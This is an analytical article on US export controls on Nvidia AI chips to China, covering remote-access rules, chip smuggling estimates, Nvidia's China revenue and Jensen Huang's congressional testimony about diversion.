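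Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to compute could slow the development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target. These are only predictions, but executives don't usually exaggerate bad news to their own shareholders, and both men sounded as though China was short of chips. Analysts who spoke to Kok and colleagues expected a significant setback in the near term, followed by a stronger push for Chinese chips.

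### Smuggled and rented compute

The same report cites an estimate from the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas compute would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is more than Huawei would produce in 2027 in McGuire's middle scenario. Huawei would make 2 million chips in that scenario, but each would be weaker than a 910C, so together they would equal fewer than 1.2 million H100s.

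Smuggling adds to this. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 7,500 of the 200-kilowatt machines Huang has described. The estimate relies partly on private sources, and public trade figures can't confirm it because they count AI servers together with ordinary ones. McGuire says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also illicitly made nearly 3 million silicon dies for Huawei's own chips in 2023 and 2024.

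This leakage makes the effect of the controls very hard to measure. When a Chinese laboratory releases a model only a few months behind the American frontier, it may have trained the model with or without Nvidia's chips. Huawei's sales are an unreliable guide to Chinese manufacturing if TSMC made many of the dies. Leakage also weakens both of the disputed effects, because it gives China compute that the controls were meant to deny and reduces the pressure to switch to Chinese chips.

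Renting was especially important to Huang's argument because developers who rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia still write for CUDA. The remote-access rule could therefore push more of them towards Huawei than the ban on sales did. It should also be a clearer test of whether export controls work than the earlier controls were, because it closes their largest legal gap. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, the controls are working as their supporters hope. Huang's warning will look more plausible if those models keep pace and start to run best on Huawei's chips.

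## What does Nvidia gain from selling to China, and does that weaken its argument?

Nvidia would probably earn more if Washington took Huang's advice, as his critics often point out, but the size of that potential gain has changed a good deal. China brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, and that share halved over the next year because sales elsewhere grew so fast.

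### How much money is at stake?

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for the financial year that ended in late January 2026, divides revenue by where customers have their headquarters and counts Hong Kong as part of China.

| Year ending | Revenue from China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
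| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's China revenue figure depends on how sales are counted. For the year to January 2025, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* gives only $17.1 billion for China, based on Nvidia's older method, which went by the customer's billing address.

Oddly, Chinese customers spent $19.7 billion on Nvidia products in a year when Huang described the company as "100% out of China". Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when Washington began requiring licences. After that, it earned only about $60 million from licensed H20s, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. That leaves $15 billion. Video-game chips can't explain all of it, because Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue was $16 billion.

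Nvidia doesn't break the Chinese total down by product. The rest may have included networking equipment and chips too weak to need a licence. Computer makers headquartered in China may also have bought chips for machines they sold elsewhere. Huang was presumably talking only about AI chips delivered to China itself.

The table also leaves out chips that companies based outside China bought and then rented to Chinese customers. November's remote-access rule threatens those sales, so Nvidia's stake in China may be larger than its reported Chinese revenue.

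The block on the H20 also left Nvidia with unsold chips designed for China. In April 2025 the company warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge, and it eventually recorded $4.5 billion for surplus chips and parts it had promised to buy. That was about 3.5% of its operating profit for the year.

Huang prefers to cite a larger number. On a 2025 earnings call, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). That was his figure for the whole market, and Nvidia would not have won all of it. At Nvidia's sales rate in spring 2025, $50 billion was more than a quarter of its annual revenue. It is about 11% at the rate of the quarter to October 2026, when Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, though the Chinese market has presumably grown too.

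The US government wanted a share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales to China. Its 15% of H20 revenue would come to just $9 million on sales of $60 million. For the H200, it takes 25% through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia sends them through the United States for inspection, where the government charges the tariff before they go on to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is easier to defend than an export levy.

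Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to make its products. If the tariff applies to the full sale price and Nvidia bears it, the US government would take a third of that gross profit, leaving Nvidia about 50 cents of each dollar of H200 sales.

Nvidia's H200 sales to China began late and stayed small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2% of its revenue. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no such sales, and would have beaten that forecast by more than $5 billion without them. Its revenue grew by $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, about as much as Chinese customers had spent in the whole previous financial year.

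### Did Nvidia's market share really fall to zero?

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia "went from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). But the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia held 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

The figures cover different periods. In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%. So the 95% dates from around 2021, before the controls, and the zero refers to new sales in autumn 2025. Hutong's estimate covers a full year, including the months when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely.

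Timing alone doesn't explain the difference. If Nvidia had held 95% of the market until early April 2025 and nothing afterwards, and Chinese companies had bought chips at a steady pace, its share for the year would have been only about a quarter. For Nvidia to reach 55%, those companies must have bought very heavily before the cut-off, or Hutong must be counting chips that arrived by other routes, such as smuggling.

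Huang blamed the loss on American policy ("whatever policy we implemented"), but Beijing was also discouraging purchases. A month later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large orders had not appeared because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). By then Nvidia had American licences to sell the H20, so Beijing was partly responsible for the last stage of the fall. The earlier stage, from 95% to 50%, happened while Washington still let Nvidia sell weakened chips.

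### What does a lost Chinese sale cost?

In its results for that same quarter, Nvidia quoted Huang as saying "cloud GPUs are sold out". If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it can sell Microsoft a chip that it can't sell Alibaba, and it loses almost nothing. It might even earn more, since the American sale doesn't carry the 25% charge. Scarcity also strengthens the case for controls, because a chip sold to China may be one fewer for an American buyer. The Trump administration made adequate American supply a condition of the H200 sales.

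The calculation changes if something other than chips is scarce. Nvidia warned in its annual report that shortages of energy, data centres or capital could hold back its revenue. If American customers run out of electricity before Nvidia runs out of chips, sales to China would add to American sales rather than replacing them. Each $10 billion of lost sales in China would then cost Nvidia about $7.5 billion in gross profit, or $5 billion after the US government's share. The H200 is also an older product, so American companies may not want all the H200s that Nvidia could sell in China.

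The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could be another problem. Nvidia can't have counted most of them in its $2.4 billion of Chinese sales, because that would come to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. If Beijing never lets the chips in, someone will have to resell them or take a loss. They should at least be easier to resell than H20s, which were designed for China alone.

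China could be worth much more to Nvidia in the long run because of lock-in. A programmer who learns CUDA today may steer purchases toward Nvidia's chips for decades. Nvidia told investors that if developers run open-source AI on competitors' platforms, "it could reduce demand for our products and services". Companies list even unlikely risks in annual reports, so this is weak evidence that the danger is large, but it does suggest that Huang didn't invent his argument for politicians in Washington.

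Nvidia and the United States would both like the world's developers to use American chips, but their interests differ when those chips cause harm. If Chinese laboratories use them to build better hacking tools or weapons, Nvidia still keeps its profit, and other people suffer most of the harm. Huang's financial interest therefore gives him a reason to give more weight to losing developers than to the danger of China having extra compute, which is roughly how he weighed them in his answer to Patel.

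### The shipment halt and the hearings

Nvidia has a large financial interest in selling to China. The country, including Hong Kong, accounted for about $17 billion of its revenue in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the total, and Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI market could reach about $50 billion within a few years. That interest is a reason to scrutinize his case against export controls, but it doesn't show that the case is wrong. His claim that the controls push Chinese developers toward domestic chips has to be judged on the evidence.

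Kress, who became interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports anyway, so Nvidia gave up little by stopping.

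On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and it must meet at least quarterly and hire independent experts. Nvidia's trade compliance team now reports directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. This change is sensible because the people who vet customers can take a problem to directors who don't run the sales business, though the arrangement is too new to have a track record.

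Nvidia reinstated Huang at Trump's behest 11 days after announcing his resignation, according to ABC News. His view of chip sales had not changed, and he repeated his case against a complete ban in written remarks to lawmakers.

Two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors on 1 December, chiefly about Megaspeed and whether it had passed restricted chips on to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a release from the committee's Republicans, lists things he could not recall or did not know, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and why it had stopped. The release is hostile to Huang, but CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* similarly reports that he largely answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know" during nearly 12 hours of questioning.

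Huang remembered more when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Asked about Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, he said that when Nvidia inspected the company's data centres, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Huang's changing account of smuggling

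In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That was already doubtful, because in February Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers that officials suspected contained Nvidia chips. Nvidia then got some evidence of its own, though not proof, when Megaspeed was reluctant to open its boxes.

At the House interview, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. In the Senate he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He added in his written statement that no company could stop smuggling alone.

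Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to investors in order to justify his sales. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records her charge that he had spent years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. When she challenged him about his past statements, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

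Huang lied only if he knew his claim was false, and the public evidence doesn't establish what he knew. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Still, his defence is much narrower than his original claim. In his statement, he said only that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was diverting them to China or planning to. A company that never checked its customers could truthfully say the same. Nvidia did check Megaspeed and cut it off, which counts in its favour.

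Smuggling may also involve more money than the licensed trade. The quantity of smuggled chips that SemiAnalysis estimated is equivalent in power to about 7,500 of the $3 million machines Huang has described, which would cost about $22.5 billion. That is about nine times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter, though the conversion is rough because smugglers carry many kinds of hardware. Nvidia gets paid when it first sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up and whether or not Nvidia knows. Stricter checks could reduce its sales, so its assurances about smuggling needed outside confirmation from the start.

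### Do the supporters of controls have interests too?

Huang's complaint that the controls benefit "one company" was apparently aimed at Anthropic. A broader version of this charge is that American AI laboratories want protection from competitors. They could indeed benefit from the controls, because Chinese laboratories are weaker rivals with less compute, and some of the chips that don't go to China may go to American laboratories instead.

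But Anthropic also gave up some revenue over China when it stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. The two companies are also financially linked, because Nvidia agreed two months later to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. And more than "one company" supports the controls, which have backers in both parties in Congress.

A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, especially when that person holds the evidence. Huang's assurance about smuggling was such a claim, and it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's statements about the dangers of models that only it can fully test deserve the same suspicion. A financial interest is also a reason to look for what someone leaves out, such as Beijing's part in Nvidia's lost sales.

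But Nvidia's interest in selling to China doesn't make Huang's argument wrong. His case that a closed market strengthens Huawei depends on how many chips China can make and whether programmers will leave CUDA, and anyone can investigate both without trusting him. Likewise, Amodei's claim that more chips would help China build stronger AI isn't false just because Anthropic would benefit from less competition. Nvidia makes much the same claim when it sells chips to its customers.
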